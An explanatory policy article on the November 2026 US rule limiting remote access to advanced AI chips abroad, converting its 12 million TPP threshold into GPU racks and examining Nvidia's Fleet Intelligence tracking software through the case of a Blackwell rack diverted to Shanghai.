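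If a foreign data centre starts serving covered companies above the threshold after its hardware is delivered, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the hardware. Operators that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company assembling machines abroad can't rely on the usual allowance for small amounts of American content when it knows that the finished machine is for a prohibited use.

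The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which use networks "to share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". An operator that provides 5 million TPP to Chinese customers at each of three linked sites would reach a total of 15 million and need a licence. The unit is therefore a pool of capacity, which may span several countries. Its boundary depends on how the operator runs its software, much as the boundary of a scale-up domain depends on how its switches are configured.

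A customer could still rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them exceeding the threshold. The rule's effect on several customers at one site is less clear. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold in terms of access for "a Restricted Country-headquartered company", while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access that covered companies receive, in the plural. If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 7 million TPP in the same building, the first description suggests that nobody needs a licence, and the second that the operator does.

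The rule exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. It also doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because hardware installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent more than 12 million TPP in Virginia without triggering the rule.

### An older rule with a different test

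BIS also claims some of the earlier renting was already illegal. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now says this always covered a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, defined as having more than 50% of the total compute. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation themselves.

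The two tests can give opposite results. A Chinese company renting 600 of the 1,000 H100s at a small site would have access to 9.5 million TPP, below the new threshold of 12 million, but it would be using 60% of the site, so only the older rule would apply. At the dense rating explained below, a Chinese customer at the planned Japanese site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs would reach the new threshold with 86 GPUs (0.3% of the total), so only the new rule would apply.

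The legal basis for the new rule is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it. BIS's announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule was issued as an interim final rule, so it took effect before public comment, which closes on 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites among the main points companies should consider raising, so the 12 million threshold may change.

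### New destinations and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. This control depends on the destination, so a single rack for a Brazilian hospital would need a licence even if no Chinese customer used it. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports on the items. Holland & Knight also describes a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies. The Commerce Secretary can add countries.

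The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for allies and small orders, and it introduced controls on the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule.

### What 12 million TPP comes to in racks

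The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s. Converting it into racks requires a rating for the GPUs inside, and the right rating is not always obvious. The National Law Review's estimates use 36,000 TPP for the GPUs of a GB200 rack and 54,000 for those of a GB300 rack, the figures for the B200 and B300. Nvidia rates the GPUs in its racks somewhat higher than that, at about 40,000 and 60,000. AMD's advertised speed for the MI455X, about 40 petaflops on four-bit numbers, gives 160,000. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. Advertised speeds already include the factor of 2, so the TPP is simply the speed in trillions times the number of bits.)

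| Rack of 72 GPUs | TPP per GPU | TPP per rack | Racks equal to 12 million TPP | Full racks needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72, B200 rating | 36,000 | 2.6 million | 4.6 | 5 |
| GB200 NVL72, rack rating | 40,000 | 2.9 million | 4.2 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72, B300 rating | 54,000 | 3.9 million | 3.1 | 4 |
| GB300 NVL72, rack rating | 60,000 | 4.3 million | 2.8 | 3 |
| Helios | 160,000 | 11.5 million | 1.04 | 2 |
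| Vera Rubin NVL72, dense figure | 140,000 | 10.1 million | 1.2 | 2 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, headline figure | 200,000 | 14.4 million | 0.8 | 1 |

The choice of rating doesn't matter for the GB200, since five racks exceed the threshold either way, but it determines whether a customer may rent three GB300 racks. A single Helios rack falls 4% short of the threshold, so a slightly faster version of the MI455X would put it over.

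Vera Rubin is the awkward case because whether one rack exceeds the threshold depends on the number format used to calculate TPP. Nvidia's headline speed for a Rubin GPU, 50 petaflops in its four-bit format, NVFP4, gives 200,000 TPP, which puts the rack over. The GPU's eight-bit speed, 17.5 petaflops, gives 140,000, which puts the rack under.

BIS would probably count the second. The technical notes to 3A090 base TPP on dense matrices, in which a chip gains no speed by skipping zeros, and Nvidia reaches 50 petaflops with hardware that compresses data as it works. Its four-bit figure for training, 35 petaflops, gives 140,000, the same as the eight-bit figure. Four-bit speeds can still count, because the notes take the highest result across bit lengths. The B300's 54,000, for example, comes from a four-bit speed. But the notes also rely on the highest rate that the maker claims, and BIS is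 not known to have published a ruling on Rubin. An exporter that wants to sell a single rack to a Chinese-owned customer would be wise to ask BIS first.

Even two racks provide very little computing power for a large training run. Xu and colleagues' estimate for training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days is equivalent to about 293 million TPP, so a company with 12 million would need about four years. BIS says it wants to keep covered companies from training advanced models on American chips, but the threshold is low enough to also restrict much smaller projects and the running of finished models.

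### Counting racks or counting TPP

If BIS had set the limit at five racks, about what the threshold comes to with GB200s, customers could have more than tripled their capacity within the limit by moving to Vera Rubin. Five GB200 racks have 14 million TPP, while five Vera Rubin racks have 50 million. Under the TPP threshold, the number of racks a customer may rent without a licence fell from four to one between the two generations, without any change to the rule.

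That adjustment is an advantage only if 12 million TPP remains a sensible threshold. It will be a smaller share of a leading company's capacity each year, and BIS will eventually have to decide whether to raise it. The threshold also measures speed, not total work. BIS appears to attach no minimum period to it, so renting 24 million TPP for one month would need a licence but renting 11.9 million for a year would not, even though the second customer could do almost six times as much computing.

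TPP can also be a poor guide to what a machine is useful for, because it leaves out memory and network speed. Two racks with the same TPP could differ greatly in how quickly they answer users' questions. A rack count has the same weakness, and it also ignores differences in what each rack holds.

Racks are much easier to inspect, though. An inspector can count them, and satellite images or power bills can provide a rough check. TPP isn't visible, so an inspector has to identify the chips, find their ratings and add them up. The November threshold also depends on who is renting the chips. An operator could have 100 Vera Rubin racks and need no licence under § 744.24, while a neighbour with two racks could need one because both racks serve a Chinese company. Inspecting the hardware wouldn't show the difference. BIS relies on customer records and corporate ownership checks instead, and there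 is no mention of hardware attestation in the law firms' accounts of the rule.

### What other schemes have counted

The Diffusion Rule also used TPP. It would have let a buyer in many countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as about 1,700 advanced GPUs. Exporters using this exception would have had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to JD Supra. The table converts these limits, using 40,000 TPP for the GPUs in a GB200 rack and the dense figure for Vera Rubin.

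| Limit | H100s | GB200 racks | Vera Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million TPP: notify BIS of the shipment | 202 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 12 million TPP: November 2026 threshold | 758 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 26.9 million TPP: yearly allowance per buyer | 1,699 | 9.3 | 2.7 |

Other parts of the Diffusion Rule set limits as shares. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies with worldwide approval would have had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. A share needs no adjustment for new hardware, but the regulator has to know everything the company owns. A January 2026 rule on sales of some chips to China and Macau also used a share, limiting shipments of a product there to 50% of its shipments to US customers (Federal Register, 2026).

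BIS has used cruder measures where it didn't know which chips were involved. In May 2025 it advised exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts. Ignoring the building's cooling, 10 megawatts could run about 70 GB300 racks at full power, or more than 20 times the November threshold. For chips from designers it has not approved, BIS has let foundries and packaging companies use a verified transistor count as evidence that a chip isn't controlled. The November rule narrows that option.

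In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That is about 486 racks each if they buy GB300s. If "equivalent" refers to TPP, at 54,000 per GB300 GPU, each buyer could instead have 13,500 Rubin GPUs, or 188 racks. Another measure, such as memory, would give a different number. Negotiators might prefer this wording because people can picture 35,000 chips more easily than 1.89 billion TPP, but an inspector would need the conversion in writing.

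Importing countries can also count GPUs. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use. An exporter could compare those disclosures with what a Malaysian operator tells it.

### A certified value for each rack model

Regulators could combine the two approaches by giving each rack model an official TPP value. Inspectors would count the racks of each model, multiply each count by that model's value and add the results. For a site with ten GB300 racks, four Vera Rubin racks and two Helios racks, the total would be ten times the GB300 value, plus four times the Vera Rubin value, plus twice the Helios value.

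(10 × 4.32) + (4 × 10.08) + (2 × 11.52) = 106.6 million TPP

The count of 16 racks alone would give little information about the site, but anyone could check that count by walking through the site with a list.

Much of this exists already. Licence applicants have been adding up the TPP of each item they export, and with one official figure per model, exporters would not each have to do the calculation and perhaps choose different ratings. The January 2026 rule also set a precedent for testing by requiring independent laboratories in the United States to verify the performance of the chips it covered before export (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A similar test of Rubin would settle whether the rack counts as 10.1 million or 14.4 million TPP.

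The certificate should probably give a value for each compute tray as well as for the full rack, because a rack can run with trays missing. A Vera Rubin tray, which has four GPUs, would have a value of 560,000. The signed rack inventory would show how many trays were present, and the regulator would subtract the value of any missing trays from the rack's total. Changes to network adapters or management software wouldn't affect the figure, but a new type of GPU in the same rack design would need a new certificate.

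The certified value would also need a version number. If chip makers adopt shorter number formats, BIS may have to change the formula, and the value of every existing rack could change with it. Limits set under the old formula would then need conversion, as the Gulf deals do. But regulators could do this once for each rack model and publish the results, instead of leaving it to each exporter.

To apply the November rule, a regulator would still need to know which company uses each tray. An operator could provide a signed record of how it divides a rack among its customers, and the regulator could add up each customer's tray values. The record would be harder to falsify if the switches signed it, since they enforce the division. It could show that a customer named in the contract used 18 trays in March, but not that a company in Shanghai owns that customer, so ownership checks would still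 depend on paperwork.

A certificate would not show where a rack is after delivery, and a diverted rack would keep the same certified value. An exporter that promised BIS to supply a site in Singapore would need another way to know that the racks were still there.

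## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the diverted Blackwell servers

An exporter can check whether a rack is still at the agreed site by sending someone to look or by having the machine report its location. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Blackwell rack was in a Shanghai data centre, although shipping one to China requires a US licence. The rack's maker traced it to a customer in Malaysia. On the day the maker confirmed this, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to run its reporting software, Fleet Intelligence.

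### What reached Shanghai

Bloomberg found the rack through loan documents, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72 as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the lender's filings gave a serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed the maker as Taiwan's Gigabyte Technology and gave a model name that matched its 72-GPU rack. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the hardware.

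Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that on 30 November a Gigabyte spokesman said the company had traced it to a Malaysian customer, which Gigabyte didn't name. Gigabyte had shipped the rack in late 2025 as a sample unit, with export permits and an agreement barring resale to restricted destinations, and had then made smaller deliveries to the same customer. Gigabyte also said it did not know how the equipment got to Shanghai and that no American or Taiwanese investigator had contacted it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia enfrenta nuevas dudas por el posible desvío de chips restringidos* (2026).

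Gigabyte therefore confirmed the sale, but the evidence for the location comes from the loan paperwork. Together, the two make it likely that a full NVL72 reached the site, but a serial number doesn't show whether all 72 GPUs are still inside.

The other hardware at the site is harder to classify. Shanghai Kezhan, a second company there, described a "GB200 server" when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. If it used the name correctly, this could be a whole rack or one compute tray, but not an eight-GPU Blackwell server, because those don't use Nvidia's Grace CPU. Kezhan also disclosed 32 servers with H200 GPUs, from the older Hopper generation, without serial numbers. If each holds the usual eight GPUs, their total TPP is about 4.1 million, roughly the same as the GB300 rack's.

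Kezhan had also received an $11 million shipment in May 2025, flown from Malaysia to Shanghai. The customs document listed the goods as "storage chassis" but used the product code for computing servers. Each unit was priced at $264,108, so the shipment held about 42. Bloomberg considered that price too high for a storage chassis but in the right range for a Hopper server.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

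Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring GPU health, and made it generally available in May 2026. It is free and consists of an agent that runs on the operator's machines and a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

1. The operator creates an enrolment token and installs the agent, with administrator rights, on every server that contains GPUs. In an NVL72 that means each of the 18 compute trays.
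2. The operator enrols the server and gives it two labels, a compute zone (its location) and a node group (usually machines of a similar type).
3. The agent reads the power use, temperature, workload and errors of the GPUs and sends them to the service. It can't change any settings.
4. Once a day, or on request, each GPU signs measurements of its firmware. The agent forwards them to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail.

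Step 4 provides a way to attest the NVL72's GPUs without a confidential virtual machine, which the rack's confidential-computing instructions do not. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the check works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only on systems that are not in confidential-computing mode. It has an Arm version, so it should run on the rack's Grace CPUs. Hopper GPUs appear in the inventory but don't attest, so Fleet Intelligence could have listed Kezhan's 32 servers without any cryptographic proof of what was in them.

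Fleet Intelligence attests individual GPUs but uses the server as its unit for everything else. The pages described in Nvidia's *Inventory* list machines by zone or group, with no level for the rack, so an NVL72 would appear as 18 machines. An operator could put each rack's trays in their own node group, but the service does not check that the trays in a group share a rack.

Location data comes from two sources that differ greatly in reliability. The operator supplies the compute zone label, so a server in Shanghai could be labeled "Malaysia". Nvidia can also estimate the country from how long a machine takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

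Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 37 milliseconds for a reply from Shanghai. A reply within five milliseconds would prove that whatever sent it was less than 500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network itself may be slow.

This works only if the GPU itself answers the timing request. Otherwise, ordinary software on a cheap computer in Malaysia could answer it while GPUs in Shanghai signed the daily attestation. To prevent this, the GPU would have to sign the timed answer, and its signing time would have to be short and predictable. Nvidia has not said how it will verify location during audits (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026).

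The operator sees all of its own data on a dashboard and creates the access keys for other users. Nvidia stores the data on its servers for 365 days by default and also collects anonymous fault data from all customers. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

An operator can also download an inventory report signed by Nvidia. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, so a regulator could detect whether the operator had edited the report. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, the list includes when each server enrolled and when any server was removed. But a server that never enrolled would not appear in the report.

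### From option to requirement

In early November Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware. The software is meant to show Commerce Department auditors which chips these companies have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that it disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty.

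Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, equivalent to about 1,400 racks of 72. That is fewer than the hundreds of thousands of GPUs Nvidia says it has run in its own DGX Cloud. The Fleet Intelligence figure counts GPUs with the software installed and does not measure how much diversion the software has caught.

Nvidia also said that it would visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there. In a case filed in March, US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. They describe an intermediary that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, of which some $510 million went to China within a few weeks. No court has ruled on these allegations. An inspector could detect a replica by making every GPU sign a fresh random number, since a dummy has no key, but would still have to get into the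 building. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that his general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything and blamed a supply chain in which the smuggler may be a "customers' customers' customer". The Shanghai rack fits that description because Gigabyte made it and sold it to a company that Gigabyte has not named. About a month earlier, Huang said Nvidia had counted every GPU in Megaspeed's deployments. Even if that was true, a count at one customer's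 known sites would not find a rack that someone else had bought.

Just before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the act in March. It would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism that can prevent their diversion to countries such as China. The version described in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion.

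In early December the act was not yet law, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The act would allow either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a rack inventory could qualify, though the obligation would apply to the chips. The word "prevent" may be a problem, because Fleet Intelligence only reports.

### Too big to smuggle

Huang once claimed that Blackwell racks were too big to smuggle. The weight, power draw and liquid cooling of a GB300 NVL72 make a working one hard to hide in an office or an ordinary warehouse, but not in a data centre. Megaspeed's former landlord in Malaysia reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity after ending Megaspeed's contract, and one GB300 rack would use about 0.2% of that.

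A rack's weight, power draw and cooling needs make it conspicuous, but this helps a regulator only where somebody who sees the rack will report it. Gigabyte exported this rack openly with permits, so it didn't need to be hidden on the first part of its journey. Nobody has published the route from Malaysia to Shanghai. In Shanghai, a bank accepted the rack as collateral, and the lenders, some with ties to the government, had no reason to tell the United States.

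Physical evidence may be more useful for whole sites. Bloomberg reviewed the construction plans for the Shanghai project, which local media describe as having room for up to 800,000 servers. The plans called for more computing power than Chinese chips could plausibly deliver with the planned energy supply. An analyst could draw that conclusion without knowing about any individual rack.

A smuggler could also take the rack apart and ship its 18 compute trays, which come out in minutes, in separate crates. A buyer who wanted the 72-GPU network would need the switch trays and cable cartridges too. A rule that counted only complete racks would not count the removed trays.

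Much of the hardware was never part of a rack-scale system. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarises planning documents for sites in western China that would need more than 14,000 servers with about eight GPUs each. Some of these plans may not have been carried out. C4ADS, a nonprofit, traced $13.4 million of GPUs through Southeast Asia, including AD102 chips, which Nvidia also uses in gaming cards. A register of NVL72 racks would include none of this hardware, nor would it include Nvidia's eight-GPU B300 servers, nine of which hold as many GPUs as one GB300 rack.

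### What a rack inventory would have shown

Suppose Gigabyte had signed an inventory of the rack before shipment and filed the inventory with an independent registrar, and the rack had to send the registrar an attestation every week from a declared site in Malaysia.

| Stage | What people could learn from the actual records | What the registrar would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sale, late 2025 | Gigabyte knew the serial number and the buyer | The keys, the buyer and the declared site |
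| Departure from Malaysia, date unknown | Nothing public | Within about a week, that the rack had gone silent |
| Installation in Shanghai | The lender had the serial number | Still silence, unless the new owner let the rack report |
| Bloomberg's report, November 2026 | Gigabyte matched the number to a sale | The number belonged to a rack already listed as missing |

An inventory would have helped mainly by prompting questions about the rack sooner. The serial number was enough to identify the sale, since Gigabyte confirmed the buyer within three days of Bloomberg's report. For up to a year before that report, however, no outsider is known to have asked where the rack was. If the rack had been expected to report regularly, missing reports would have prompted that question much earlier, whether it had stopped reporting or never started. Fleet Intelligence could not have done this at the time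 of the sale, because Nvidia did not make it generally available until May 2026.

The registrar would not have known why the rack was not reporting, since the customer might have switched off a sample unit after testing it. Someone would have had to visit, and if the customer had refused to let them in, the registrar would have had grounds to stop further sales. Gigabyte made smaller deliveries after the sample, which suggests that stopping sales could have made a difference.

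An inventory of the GPUs' keys would also have been better evidence after the rack was found. Checking the keys in Shanghai could show whether the 72 original GPUs were there, whereas the serial number only identifies the rack as Gigabyte sold it. If the trays had gone to different buyers, any tray that attested could still be traced to the same sale by its keys. This works only if the new owner runs an attestation that the registrar can see, which a careful smuggler would avoid.

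The inventory would also have to reach someone who could use it, and it would have had little effect if only Gigabyte and the buyer held it. Malaysia received the rack, but its government apparently had no list of Nvidia's Malaysian buyers, since on 30 November its trade minister asked Nvidia to disclose them and share its customer records. Malaysia also lacks a specific law against re-exporting chips, so it would need such a law as well as the inventory to act. BIS could act under US law but would need cooperation to inspect a site in Malaysia.

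### Objections to tracking by the vendor

Fleet Intelligence depends on the operator, who can remove the agent with a single command. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the optional version unlikely to work against smuggling because operators could decline it. Making it compulsory partly solves this, since a neocloud that wants more GPUs has a reason to comply, but a company that buys one rack to resell it has much less to lose. Because the agent's code is public, an operator could also change it to report false temperatures, workloads and compute zones, though the operator could not forge a GPU's signature.

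Customers have the opposite worry, that the software gives an American company too much access. Nvidia replies that the agent is open source and only reads data, and that its GPUs have no hardware tracking or kill switches. Outsiders can check the agent's code, but they can't see what Nvidia's cloud service does with the data. Without a kill switch, Nvidia also can't disable a diverted GPU, even when it knows where the GPU is.

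Privacy is a stronger objection. A record of power use and workload would reveal when a company was training a large model, and Nvidia runs its own cloud service. A location audit requires much less data, perhaps the GPU's identity, its country and the time of the check. Nvidia could offer regulators a version that sends only those. The agent already has an offline mode that writes its data to local files. An operator could show these to an inspector without sending them to Nvidia, but the inspector would have to trust the operator's copy.

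An industry group that includes Nvidia also objected to chip tracking, calling it untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since made its own version compulsory, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is still fair, since Nvidia has not published error rates for its location estimates or results from people trying to fool them. Foreign buyers may dislike being tracked, but Nvidia has reportedly stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Engadget, *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). Buyers there would probably accept a tracked rack over none.

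Nvidia also has a conflict of interest. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, and for years it insisted that its products had no black market. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that, after the closed hearings in the House, Representative Brian Mast said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker. An outside body would therefore have to make the comparison. If BIS required operators to send it Nvidia's signed inventory reports every week and manufacturers to send it their shipping lists, it could look for hardware listed as shipped but missing from the reports. The Shanghai rack would have been on Gigabyte's list, whether or not its buyer had installed the agent.
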